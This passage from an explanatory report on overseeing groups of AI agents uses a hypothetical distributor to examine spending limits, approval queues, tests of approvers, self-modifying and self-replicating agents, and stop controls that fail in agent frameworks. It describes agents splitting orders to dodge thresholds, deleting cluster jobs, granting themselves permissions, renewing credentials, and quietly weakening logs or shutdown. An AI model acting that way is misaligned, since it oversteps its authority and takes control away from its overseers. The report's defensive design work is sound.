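The ledger should count the whole commitment rather than the first payment. A subscription at $4,000 a month for three years is a $144,000 purchase, but it would pass a $5,000 limit if the software checked only the first invoice. Some limits should count actions instead of money. One near miss in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) involved an agent that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automated check stopped it, and a simple cap on how many machines the agents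 may touch in an hour would have done so too. The distributor might cap deletions, emails to customers and price changes in the same way.

Agents can also bypass an approval threshold by splitting a purchase. If the orchestrator tells eight sub-agents to buy 250 cartons of gloves each, at $4,500 per order, the full $36,000 is spent without approval because each order is under the $5,000 limit. US federal buying rules have long prohibited officials from splitting a purchase merely to stay under a threshold. That rule depends on the official's motive, which is a poor test for an orchestrator because it normally divides work into parts and may do so without taking the limit into account.

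A rule for agents should add up the orders instead. The ledger could total all orders for the same product, or to the same supplier, over seven days and compare that total with the threshold. The second order for 250 cartons would bring the total to $9,000, so it would go to a person for approval. This rule will produce false alarms for products the company buys constantly, so gloves may need their own weekly allowance. It will also miss purchases that share a purpose but not a product or supplier, such as the shelving, forklifts and lease for an unapproved warehouse. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same difficulty with deliberate misuse, where a harmful aim can become visible only when someone combines the harmless-looking parts. They want organisations to check the combined effect of many small permissions before granting them.

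For the largest commitments, the company can require two approvers. The second adds little if she sees the first signature and assumes that her colleague checked everything. The review works better if the company gives them different questions and hides each answer until both have replied. On a $5 million contract, a buyer might confirm that the company needs the goods at that price, while someone in finance calls the supplier on a known number to confirm the bank details.

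### How many requests people can review

Suppose these limits send 400 requests a day to the buying staff. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours, a full day's work for nearly three people. One person reviewing all 400 in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. If the limits sent only 40 requests, the staff could review them in two hours at three minutes each, or take the same 20 hours and give each request half an hour.

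Reid and colleagues say that one way groups of agents fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. Code review at one software company is an example. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer using AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the company had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each had doubled.

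| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month, and that number stayed nearly the same while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, almost none of which went to the extra requests. In a separate survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

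It is less clear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat at the company, perhaps because automated review made up for the lost attention, or perhaps because the silent approvals had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate doesn't count defects that nobody has reversed or problems that make code harder to maintain. Their review figures also describe a trend at one company, without a comparison group. In any case, the flat rate offers the distributor little reassurance, because payments, unlike most bad code changes, often can't be undone.

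The distributor could cut its approval requests from 400 to 40 mainly by making more actions reversible, while still asking about dangerous ones as often as before. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the distributor's agents made 5,000 calls a day and the same share applied, about 40 would be irreversible. The rest could run under the shared budget and the four o'clock delay.

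The manager could also approve a purchasing plan each morning and let the agents place orders within it. The plan would need to show her quantities and totals, because approving "restock consumables" would allow almost any order. A request that nobody answers in time should count as refused. The approval system also has to block the action while the request is pending, which some agent software fails to do.

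### What approvers catch

A manageable queue gives people time to think, but they may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not report and followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments were correct.

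Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how people approve coding agents' actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The more important measure is how users respond to harmful requests.

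Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

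Adding the testers to the automated check would have helped little. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Using both would therefore have caught 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This weakens the case for using people as a second check, which assumes that their mistakes differ from the software's.

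Extra approvers wouldn't help much either. If two people each catch 13.6% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25%. It would take 16 such people to match the automated check. A low catch rate also means that errors must be more common before review is worth its cost. For the $36,000 glove order, the break-even error rate is 0.11% if the reviewer catches half of errors, and about 0.41% if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

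The 13.6% figure is probably too low for a company's own staff. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a purchasing manager would have to explain a ruinous order. Anthropic also sells the product that the comparison favours, and it published the result while making the automated check the default. Its evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

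The automated check also makes mistakes. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Overloaded approvers also turn the requests off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests disabled. The distributor's buying staff would need similar relief from 400 requests a day, and if the software didn't let them turn requests off, they could approve everything. So the approver shouldn't be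 able to change the gate's settings, and someone has to keep the number of requests low enough that she doesn't want to change them.

### Whether approval makes a bad system look safe

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Its author, Ben Green of the University of Michigan, argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight gives agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and shifts blame for mistakes onto the person at the end of the process.

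The distributor's board could make the same mistake. It might refuse to let agents sign supply contracts alone, but agree if a person approves each one. If that person approves nearly everything, the board has accepted a risk it meant to refuse. The approval step has then made things worse, because without it the board wouldn't have let the agents sign.

The evidence is mixed on whether Green's criticism applies only to routine approvals and not to a few well-informed ones. Anthropic's testers did better early in a session than after 50 requests, which suggests that fewer requests help. But even early on, they missed about five dangerous commands in six, so limiting the number of requests isn't enough.

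Giving approvers better information may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Plans are easier to judge, because a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed the work. But people may reject plans because they want a different feature or a simpler design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

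A request to the distributor's buying staff could show the order, the commit point, the cost of undoing the order, the whole group's spending that day, and the stock record that led to the order. The agent's explanation should come last, if at all. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated check because a persuasive justification could lead the check to a bad decision. The check also did worse in tests that included both these explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions. Those tests didn't involve human approvers, but people are probably no harder to persuade.

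Tomašev and colleagues recommend making approval take more effort when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for example by requiring the approver to write a reason, and letting routine work through without the extra effort. Too many of these demands would cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because most of them are false.

None of this answers Green's objection until someone shows that the approvals work. Green similarly proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it properly. A company can easily collect at least the evidence about oversight.

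### Testing approvers with planted requests

Airports have tested baggage screeners for years by adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and recording whether the screener stops it. The distributor can test purchase approvals the same way. Someone outside the buying team writes requests that a good approver should refuse, such as an order for recalled gloves, an order from a familiar supplier with a new bank account, or an order for ten times the quantity the stock record supports. The software mixes these into the queue, and the buying staff know that tests happen but not when.

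Approving a planted request must not place a real order. In Anthropic's experiment only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command could not run it. The distributor's gate should likewise show the request and record the answer without sending anything to the ordering system. Agents shouldn't write the test requests or be able to see which requests are tests, since an agent with access to that list could tell when nobody was testing.

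If the company plants three bad requests a day among 40 real ones, the approver will see 60 planted requests in four working weeks. If she refuses 48, her catch rate is about 80%, give or take ten percentage points. If she refuses all 60, the company can say with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5% of requests like these. It also has to count how many good requests she refuses, because an approver who refused everything would catch every planted request.

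The tests may improve attention as well as measure it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real bad orders may be even rarer, perhaps one in 1,000. Three planted requests in 43 would raise the share of bad ones to about 7%, giving the approver reason to expect one every day. When the company interprets the results, it should consider that her catch rate would probably fall if the tests stopped.

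Planted requests test approvers only on mistakes that someone thought of. An approver might catch every altered bank account but miss an error that no human buyer would make. Adding real mistakes and near misses from the agents' logs would help, as would changing the style of the test requests often enough that approvers don't learn to recognise them.

Before running the tests, the manager should decide what catch rate would be good enough, because it is easy to accept 50% afterwards. If the rate falls short, she can shorten the queue, improve the information on the screen or rotate the staff more often, and test again. If it stays low, the company shouldn't count approval as a safeguard for that kind of decision and would have to rely on the shared budget and the delay. Where those can't contain the loss, as with a $5 million contract, a person should negotiate and prepare the contract from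 the start instead of approving one the agents wrote.

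## Self-modification, new agents and changes to oversight

An agent's instructions, tools and permissions may change after a company approves it, but spending limits and approval gates rely on them staying the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that install plugins, rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every task), start sub-agents that nobody has listed, or load a retrained model. An agent with quite different abilities may then use the permission the company gave to the original agent.

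A mistaken glove order costs the distributor at most $36,000. Suppose an agent instead edits the stored reorder rule to double every quantity. The edit costs nothing that day, but every later order is wrong until someone finds the cause. A change to permissions can do more damage. If an agent gains the right to add suppliers, its later orders can go to companies that nobody has checked. If it can also renew its own credential, the manager may be unable to revoke that right. The possible loss depends on everything the agents do afterwards, so she can't estimate it reliably when deciding whether a review is worth its cost.

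Companies allow human staff some discretion because professional standards, supervision and the threat of dismissal or prosecution restrain them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can reproduce only some of these restraints. It can enforce separation of duties, for example, by requiring an independent party's approval, but it has no equivalent for an employee's worries about their career. This gap matters more when agents learn or modify themselves while working.

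### Which changes need a person

Most changes that agents make to themselves are small and useful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent whose memory records that a user likes automatic reminders. The user later asks to pause them during travel. A good edit keeps the old note as history and applies the new one to the travel dates. According to the survey, an edit can also widen a memory's influence, as when an agent starts applying a rule drawn from one episode to a whole class of tasks.

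Agents can keep records without asking if each note has a date and a source and the company can restore the earlier version, but a person should decide whether to turn a record into a looser rule. At the distributor, for example, "the manager accepted a late delivery from this supplier on 3 March" is a record. If an agent changes it to "Accept late deliveries from this supplier", the agent has made a new rule. A person should also decide on changes to any system prompt that contains a limit or tells the agent when to ask.

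*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a staged process for tools and code. An agent writes a new skill, a saved procedure it can reuse, and tests it in a sandbox cut off from live systems. The skill then goes to a staging library, and a person decides whether to promote it to live use. The guide also says that an agent limited to approved tools can't write a skill that exceeds its original scope, but this is too optimistic if two approved tools are harmless only when used separately. For example, if one tool reads hospitals' contract prices and another emails suppliers, a skill that joins them could send a hospital's prices to a supplier. The reviewer therefore has to look at what the whole skill does.

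A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that largely determine its behaviour. The guide treats changes to them as out of scope for agents in live use, because an agent could in principle alter its own objectives through retraining. The distributor rents its model, so the model's developer makes these changes. The distributor can still insist on staying with a fixed version until a person decides to move, which matters because the agents' track record starts again with each new version.

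A change to an agent's permissions can be an ordinary file edit, so this category is harder to recognise than it looks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs with coding agents. The system lets agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It always requires confirmation for writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because those files include the agent's own configuration, and editing it could change what the agent may do.

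| Change | Agents may do alone | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Record what happened, with date and source | Turn one case into a looser standing rule |
| Prompts | Word a sub-agent's task within its permissions | Change a limit or a duty to ask |
| Tools and code | Write and test a skill in a sandbox | Put the skill to use on live systems |
| Model weights | Nothing | Retrain a model or move to a new version |
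| Permissions | Give up a permission | Add a permission or make it last longer |

These decisions shouldn't be added to the manager's queue of pop-ups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. A request for a new permission could instead go to the manager separately, with a list of what the agents can do now and what they could do if it were granted.

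### When one agent becomes two

Inspecting each change separately isn't enough if the changes produce more agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may make certain payments, spend up to 100 units and occupy one slot on the company's live systems. The agent produces two modified versions of itself, both with harmless code changes. An inspector who compares either version with the original finds that it stays within the original's permission. If the company therefore gives each version that same permission, the two together can spend 200 units and occupy two slots.

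The inspector correctly judged whether each successor was acceptable, but nobody checked what the two could do together. If every successor were later replaced by two more on the same terms, the fifth round would leave 32 agents with permission to spend a total of 3,200 units.

A shared budget like the one the distributor uses for purchases would prevent the double spending, as long as both successors draw on it, but it wouldn't limit other kinds of authority. Zhu and Wang point out that copying can also multiply approval weight, so two copies of a reviewing agent might count as two reviewers. Successors can also combine their permissions. If one keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company, together they can send the data out, which nobody authorized.

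### Dividing authority instead of copying it

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the record of authority in a ledger that the agents can't edit. A software broker checks the ledger before allowing any protected action. Each version of an agent has its own entry, with a new serial number, the version it came from, and digital fingerprints of its code, choice of model, memory rules and several other parts. Authority belongs to the entry, so a copy of an authorized agent gets no rights from having the same code.

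Suppose the distributor's orchestrator controls the group's whole $600,000 daily budget and has spent $240,000 by noon. The engineers want to replace it with two successors, one for consumables and one for equipment. The successors can share only the remaining $360,000, perhaps as $200,000 and $160,000. In the version Zhu and Wang built, each type of permission also goes to only one successor. If the consumables agent receives the right to issue refunds, the equipment agent can't issue them.

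The old orchestrator has to lose its authority in the same transaction that activates the new ones. If the engineers activated the new ones first and the system crashed before it retired the old one, all three could spend money. If they retired the old one first, a crash could leave no orchestrator to order gloves. With a single transaction, a crash leaves either the old orchestrator active or both new ones.

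Each entry also lists all of the agent's ancestors. When the manager revokes a version, the ledger permanently adds it to a list of revoked ancestors. The broker checks this list at every action, so nobody has to find descendants that were offline when the version was revoked. The broker will refuse them as soon as they try to act. A descendant can continue only under a new grant from someone whose own authority doesn't come from the revoked line.

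Engineers often respond to a bad update by restoring an earlier version, which could also restore its old permissions. Under the proposal, a restored version counts as a new one, so it needs fresh approval. Anything its predecessors used still comes out of its limit. In one test, the agents had used 90 of 100 tokens, and the successor could use only the remaining ten.

Finally, an agent can't certify its own successor. Whoever approves a new version must answer to a different controller from whoever proposed it, and extra copies or aliases under the proposer's control don't count. This rule works only if the company truthfully records who controls whom. It also doesn't ensure that the approver has good judgement. The distributor could satisfy it with a reviewing agent that another department controls, but if that agent ran on the same model as the proposer, it might well miss the same faults.

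### What Zhu and Wang tested

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, 14 that a good system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. Most combine a change to one part of an agent, such as its code or its memory rules, with a harmless or harmful effect. The rest involve events such as splitting an agent or restoring an old version. Zhu and Wang compared the full proposal with four simpler rules.

| Rule | Correct, out of 32 | Errors |
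|---|---|---|
| Keep trusting an agent while its session lasts | 14 | Allowed all 18 harmful cases |
| Require new approval after any change | 18 | Refused all 14 harmless cases |
| Check each new version against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Missed the copied budget and two cases of inherited authority |
| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 | Missed nine, including splits and restored versions |
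| Full proposal | 32 | None |

Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and the system always recovered to either the complete old state or the complete new one. In two further tests, they connected the broker to public self-modifying systems, and each time it accepted the successor and refused the predecessor. One of these systems was the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code. In that test, the modification was a single edit they had scripted, and they didn't run the system's open-ended evolution.

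The designers wrote the test cases themselves, so a perfect score shows that the software does what they intended, but not how often real agents would get around it. The paper is a preprint, both authors work for a company called Accentrust, and the public archive leaves out the code. The four simpler rules are stripped-down versions of ideas from other work, so their scores are weak evidence about actual products. The guarantees also cover only registered actions that pass through the broker. If the distributor's agents could still order through a supplier's website with a saved password, the ledger would have no record of those orders. The prototype also doesn't verify who is sending it a command, so a company would have to add that check.

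When a company divides authority, the parts can't add up to more than the original amount. That principle doesn't depend on these results, and a company could apply it with much simpler software.

### Rules for creating agents

New sub-agents raise the same problem as new versions, but more often. Reid and colleagues list replicating populations of agents as one of the failures that groups can produce. A limit on how many agents each one may start gives less protection than it seems to. If every agent may start four others, the first three levels below the orchestrator can hold 84 agents in total (4 + 16 + 64), more than the distributor's 60.

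The distributor therefore needs a cap on the size of the whole group as well as on depth. The simplest depth limit is one level, which lets the orchestrator start sub-agents but doesn't let them start their own. The software that issues credentials should count the agents, because an agent without a credential can't do much harm. If the cap is sixty, the software should refuse the orchestrator's request for a sixty-first credential. A crashed sub-agent should count toward the cap until its credential expires or the issuer cancels it. Otherwise the orchestrator could start a replacement while the first credential still worked.

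A cap of 60 sub-agents at once doesn't limit the total over a day. If each job takes 20 minutes, the cap still allows 4,320 sub-agents in 24 hours. A faulty orchestrator could keep starting and finishing pointless jobs without reaching the cap, so it would be sensible to add a second limit, perhaps 500 new sub-agents a day.

Ibrahim and Li require that permissions narrow at each step of a delegation chain and that agents work only under authority that comes from a user. They also attach conditions to each delegation, such as an expiry after ten seconds or a requirement to run on secure hardware. The glove sub-agent's credential already works this way. A sub-agent's permission should never outlast the orchestrator's, and neither should be able to renew its own.

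Each sub-agent also needs an owner, a named employee who can explain what it is for and shut it down. The orchestrator can't be the owner, because it may be the source of a fault. The purchasing manager would own the sub-agents that handle buying. If she leaves the company, her agents stop when their permissions expire unless someone has taken them over.

She can approve a type of agent, such as "buys one consumable from one approved supplier", instead of approving 60 agents one by one. The orchestrator can then start as many of that type as the caps allow. A new type, a new standing agent or a higher cap would need her decision.

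### AI companies building their next models

These questions are most pressing at AI companies, where agents now help build the models that will replace them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. The figure therefore measures who does the work, and a person may still decide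 what happens to the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more specific about decisions. It says that people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide when to expand, halt or release a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, so researchers are unlikely to have followed every step. But they did intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The paper describes current practice, and OpenAI doesn't promise to keep any of those decisions with people once agents can do more.

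A new model is a successor in Zhu and Wang's sense. It may take over its predecessor's jobs, credentials and place in the monitoring system, and people could easily treat these transfers as a routine upgrade. The rule against self-certification is harder to follow here than at the distributor. If the current model helps write its successor and also runs the tests the successor must pass, the people who approve the release depend on the current model's account of both the work and the tests. Some of the evidence about competence already comes from AI. For example, OpenAI used an AI classifier to work out how often its agents succeed. That seems reasonable for a progress report, but it would be weak grounds for handing over a reserved power.

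Outside evaluators could provide independent evidence if they can see enough and publish what they find. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. It also found that staff used the models mainly as assistants. But Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to take more on trust than usual. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the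 company. Their value will depend partly on what they may disclose.

### The cost to systems that adapt

Requiring a person's approval for every change would defeat the purpose of an agent that learns. It could also be unsafe, because an agent that can't correct a mistaken note will keep acting on it. In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rule that required new approval after any change blocked every harmless change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests tying a credential to fingerprints of the agent's prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels it. Memory changes constantly, so applying this strictly would keep cancelling credentials. The paper also suggests asking for new authorization only after significant changes in what an agent can do, which seems more practical.

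Suppose the distributor's agents make 300 edits to their notes in a week, ten of which would loosen a rule, and propose 20 new skills and two changes to permissions. Reviewing all 322 at ten minutes each would take about 54 hours, compared with a little over five for the 32 that need human review.

Someone still has to pick out the 32. Zhu and Wang labelled their test cases in advance as narrowing or widening an agent's authority, but real edits come without labels, and some do both, such as an edit that moves orders from one supplier to another. Any edit that nobody can classify should go to a person, which will push the number above 32. A person could instead approve a range of changes in advance. Zhu and Wang describe earlier work, Earned Authority, in which an agent keeps its permission as long as its changes stay inside limits set when it received the permission. Their ledger could then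 stop several such agents from multiplying that permission.

AI companies lose more by waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that at Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Human attention is already scarce there. If a company produces a new model every two months, a week-long review of whether to accept it makes the cycle about 12% longer. If agents shorten the cycle to two weeks, the same review makes it 50% longer, and competitors that skip the review gain much more.

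When models are replaced faster, people get less experience with each one and know less about what they are approving, so a faster cycle is a poor reason to drop human review. A company can save time by letting agents prepare the evidence and by not reviewing ordinary experiments. The case for requiring human approval is strongest for accepting a new model, giving it its predecessor's permissions, and changing the systems that monitor it, and these decisions are few compared with the number of experiments. The case is weaker for changes to prompts and skills that don't affect permissions. A company with good records and a quick way to restore old versions could reasonably delegate many of those.

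### Changing the logs, the limits, the approvers or the stop

Few agents will ask to switch off their own oversight. A request is more likely to look like routine maintenance.

An agent might propose to save storage by logging only completed orders, but the manager could then no longer see what the agents had tried and failed to do. An agent can also leave a spending limit at $50,000 but change what counts towards it, for example by moving delivery charges to another account or reclassifying final sales as reversible. An agent that assigns requests to approvers could learn which one answers fastest and send everything to her, although she may be fastest because she reads the least. And an agent that schedules work could weaken the stop by extending credentials from two hours to 30 days, or by setting up a process that restarts any agent that stops responding.

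To catch these, the manager can judge each proposal by its effect, not its label, using her earlier test of whether a change makes the agents harder to see, stop or correct. If the answer is unclear, she should treat the change as a reserved power. The settings should also be out of the agents' reach. Zhu and Wang put the ledger and the broker where agents can't modify them. The distributor can do the same for its logs, limits, list of approvers and stop controls by making changes require a credential that no agent holds. Two people should agree to any change that weakens these controls, because one person in a hurry could do as much damage as an agent. After the change, someone should test the stop control again, since a setting that looks unrelated may have affected it.

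Agents may still tighten controls on their own, for example by lowering a limit when prices look wrong. Even this needs a restriction, because an agent that sends every order to a person adds a check but can also give approvers more than they can review. The distributor could let such changes take effect at once and lapse after 24 hours unless a person confirms them. When a change lapses, the earlier setting should return, and no agent should be able to choose a different setting.

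## Making a stop order reach every agent

A stop control that no agent can alter may still miss much of the work the agents have already started. The distributor's purchasing manager learns that the orchestrator has been using corrupted stock data and decides to stop all purchasing. Her engineers end the orchestrator's process within a minute, but by then its work is spread across the computers of several companies.

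| What survives | At the distributor | Why ending the orchestrator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | 60 buyers in the middle of their jobs | Each runs as its own process |
| Queued jobs | Price changes waiting for the website to apply them | The queue is on another machine |
| Timers | A reorder due at two in the morning | The scheduler will start a new agent for it |
| Retries | A payment that got no reply | The payment software sends it again |
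| Credentials passed on | A key that lets the carrier's booking agent order lorries | The carrier's agent belongs to another company |
| Prepared payments | $36,000 for gloves, due when the lorry leaves | The supplier already has permission to charge |

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk-management guide from UC Berkeley for treating shutdown as ending a single entity. "Killing the parent does not recall the children," it says of agents that have already handed out tasks and keys. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a retry can repeat an action that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. They recommend judging controls by which unauthorised effects are still possible, as well as by what the agents visibly do. The manager could not tell from a quiet log at five past eleven whether the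 reorder due at two in the morning would still go through.

### What the stop buttons in agent software do

Companies usually build agents on a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the agents, passes results between them and provides controls for pausing and stopping. In *Stop Means Stop*, from July 2026, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks. He checked four promises that the names and documentation of the controls seem to make:

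- While a request for approval is pending, no action that the pause should hold takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a paused run resumes, no action happens twice.
- Once the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, none of the run's remaining actions takes effect.

Khan used short scripted programs without a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program tested one control and logged when the action happened and how many times. An action counted as taking effect at its commit point. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running the programs. Every framework violated at least one of its guarantees.

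| Framework | Action takes effect during an approval pause | Action happens twice after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
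| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval gate to test. In the other five frameworks, an action took effect during the pause for approval, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

This happens because frameworks save time by running several actions in one step. The distributor's orchestrator might request approval to buy ventilators and, in the same step, email the hospitals that ventilators are coming. The pause holds the purchase, but the email goes out while the manager is still reading the request. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the software can accept her answer.

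Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find which actions the pause fails to stop. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause took effect during it. None of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

Whether a cancellation worked depended on details that the manager would never see. In the Python version of LangGraph, an action written in one style stopped cleanly, but the same action finished anyway when it ran on a separate thread (a parallel line of work inside the program). In the JavaScript version, the action kept running even when written in the first style. A sturdier framework may not help much. Khan tried Temporal, a system designed to keep long jobs going through crashes, and it prevented only the repeated actions.

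### How often the approval pause fails

Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and had each attempt three tasks 100 times per task. He chose tasks that tend to trigger the failure. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek for none. Whenever a model put the two actions in the same step, the framework let the second one through. The rate therefore depends on how often a model does this, which may change with a new version of the model.

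On more ordinary tasks, the models mostly avoided the pattern from the 1,200 runs, in which a batch combined a harmless lookup with an action a company would want to approve. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs written by other researchers. The models produced 71 batches that included such an action, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time.

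This is less reassuring for a purchasing department, where one job can call for two consequential actions, such as placing an order and telling the customer about it. GPT-4o started two or more consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it jobs that call for two, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it started both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common, since 45 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench need at least two consequential changes according to its reference answers.

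*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by a single author, Khan, who also wrote the fix it recommends. It covers particular versions of open-source software and leaves out the hosted services that many companies use. Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, but none describes an action taking effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. He suggests that users may not notice when this happens. The framework developers may also consider some of the behaviour correct, since they never formally promised anything stronger.

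Others can check the results in the table fairly easily, because the test programs need no model and produce the same output each time. The frequencies are much less certain, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and nobody has measured how often the failure occurs in companies' live systems.

### A gate outside the agents' software

Khan's fix is a separate program, SoundGate, which must release each outside action before it can happen. SoundGate checks, in a fixed order, whether someone has cancelled the run, whether it has already released the same action, and whether a person has rejected the action. If any of these is true, it refuses the action. Otherwise, it holds the action if it needs approval and releases it if not. A cancelled sub-agent may keep computing, but SoundGate won't release its outside actions.

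With the gate in place, no action got through during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In 20 customer-service episodes, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes the agent submitted and added about a millisecond to each.

If a developer forgets to connect even one tool to the gate, that leaves a gap. Khan therefore also set up the operating system so that the agents' tools could reach nothing on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails the first time anyone uses it, which is a nuisance but lets the developer find the gap.

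Zhu and Wang, in their paper on revocation, tested whether an action has to be blocked at the point where it takes effect. In each test, a worker program had already scheduled an action before the stop began. The action still went through in both tries after a cancellation alone. It also went through when they withdrew the authority in a central ledger but left the receiving system unchanged. The action failed only when the receiving system began refusing the old authority, again in both tries. These were a handful of runs on local software with dummy actions, but they clearly separate the possible causes.

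The distributor's gate can hold every order that hasn't yet gone to a supplier. The supplier has already accepted the glove order, so to stop it, the supplier's system would have to check that the order is still authorised just before shipping the goods and taking the money. The distributor could require this check in its supply contracts, though a supplier of cheap consumables may refuse to build it. Payments that happen in stages, such as a card authorisation followed by a charge, need a check at each stage.

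### Withdrawing authority along the chain

A gate stops actions, but the agents still hold their credentials, some of which work on systems beyond the gate. Zhu and Wang deal with this by giving each grant of authority a generation number. To stop the agents, the company raises the number in its ledger, after which nobody can issue or pass on a credential from the old generation. Each system that can carry out an action then begins to refuse credentials with the old number. A credential passed on to a sub-agent has the same number as the original, so the company doesn't have to find it first.

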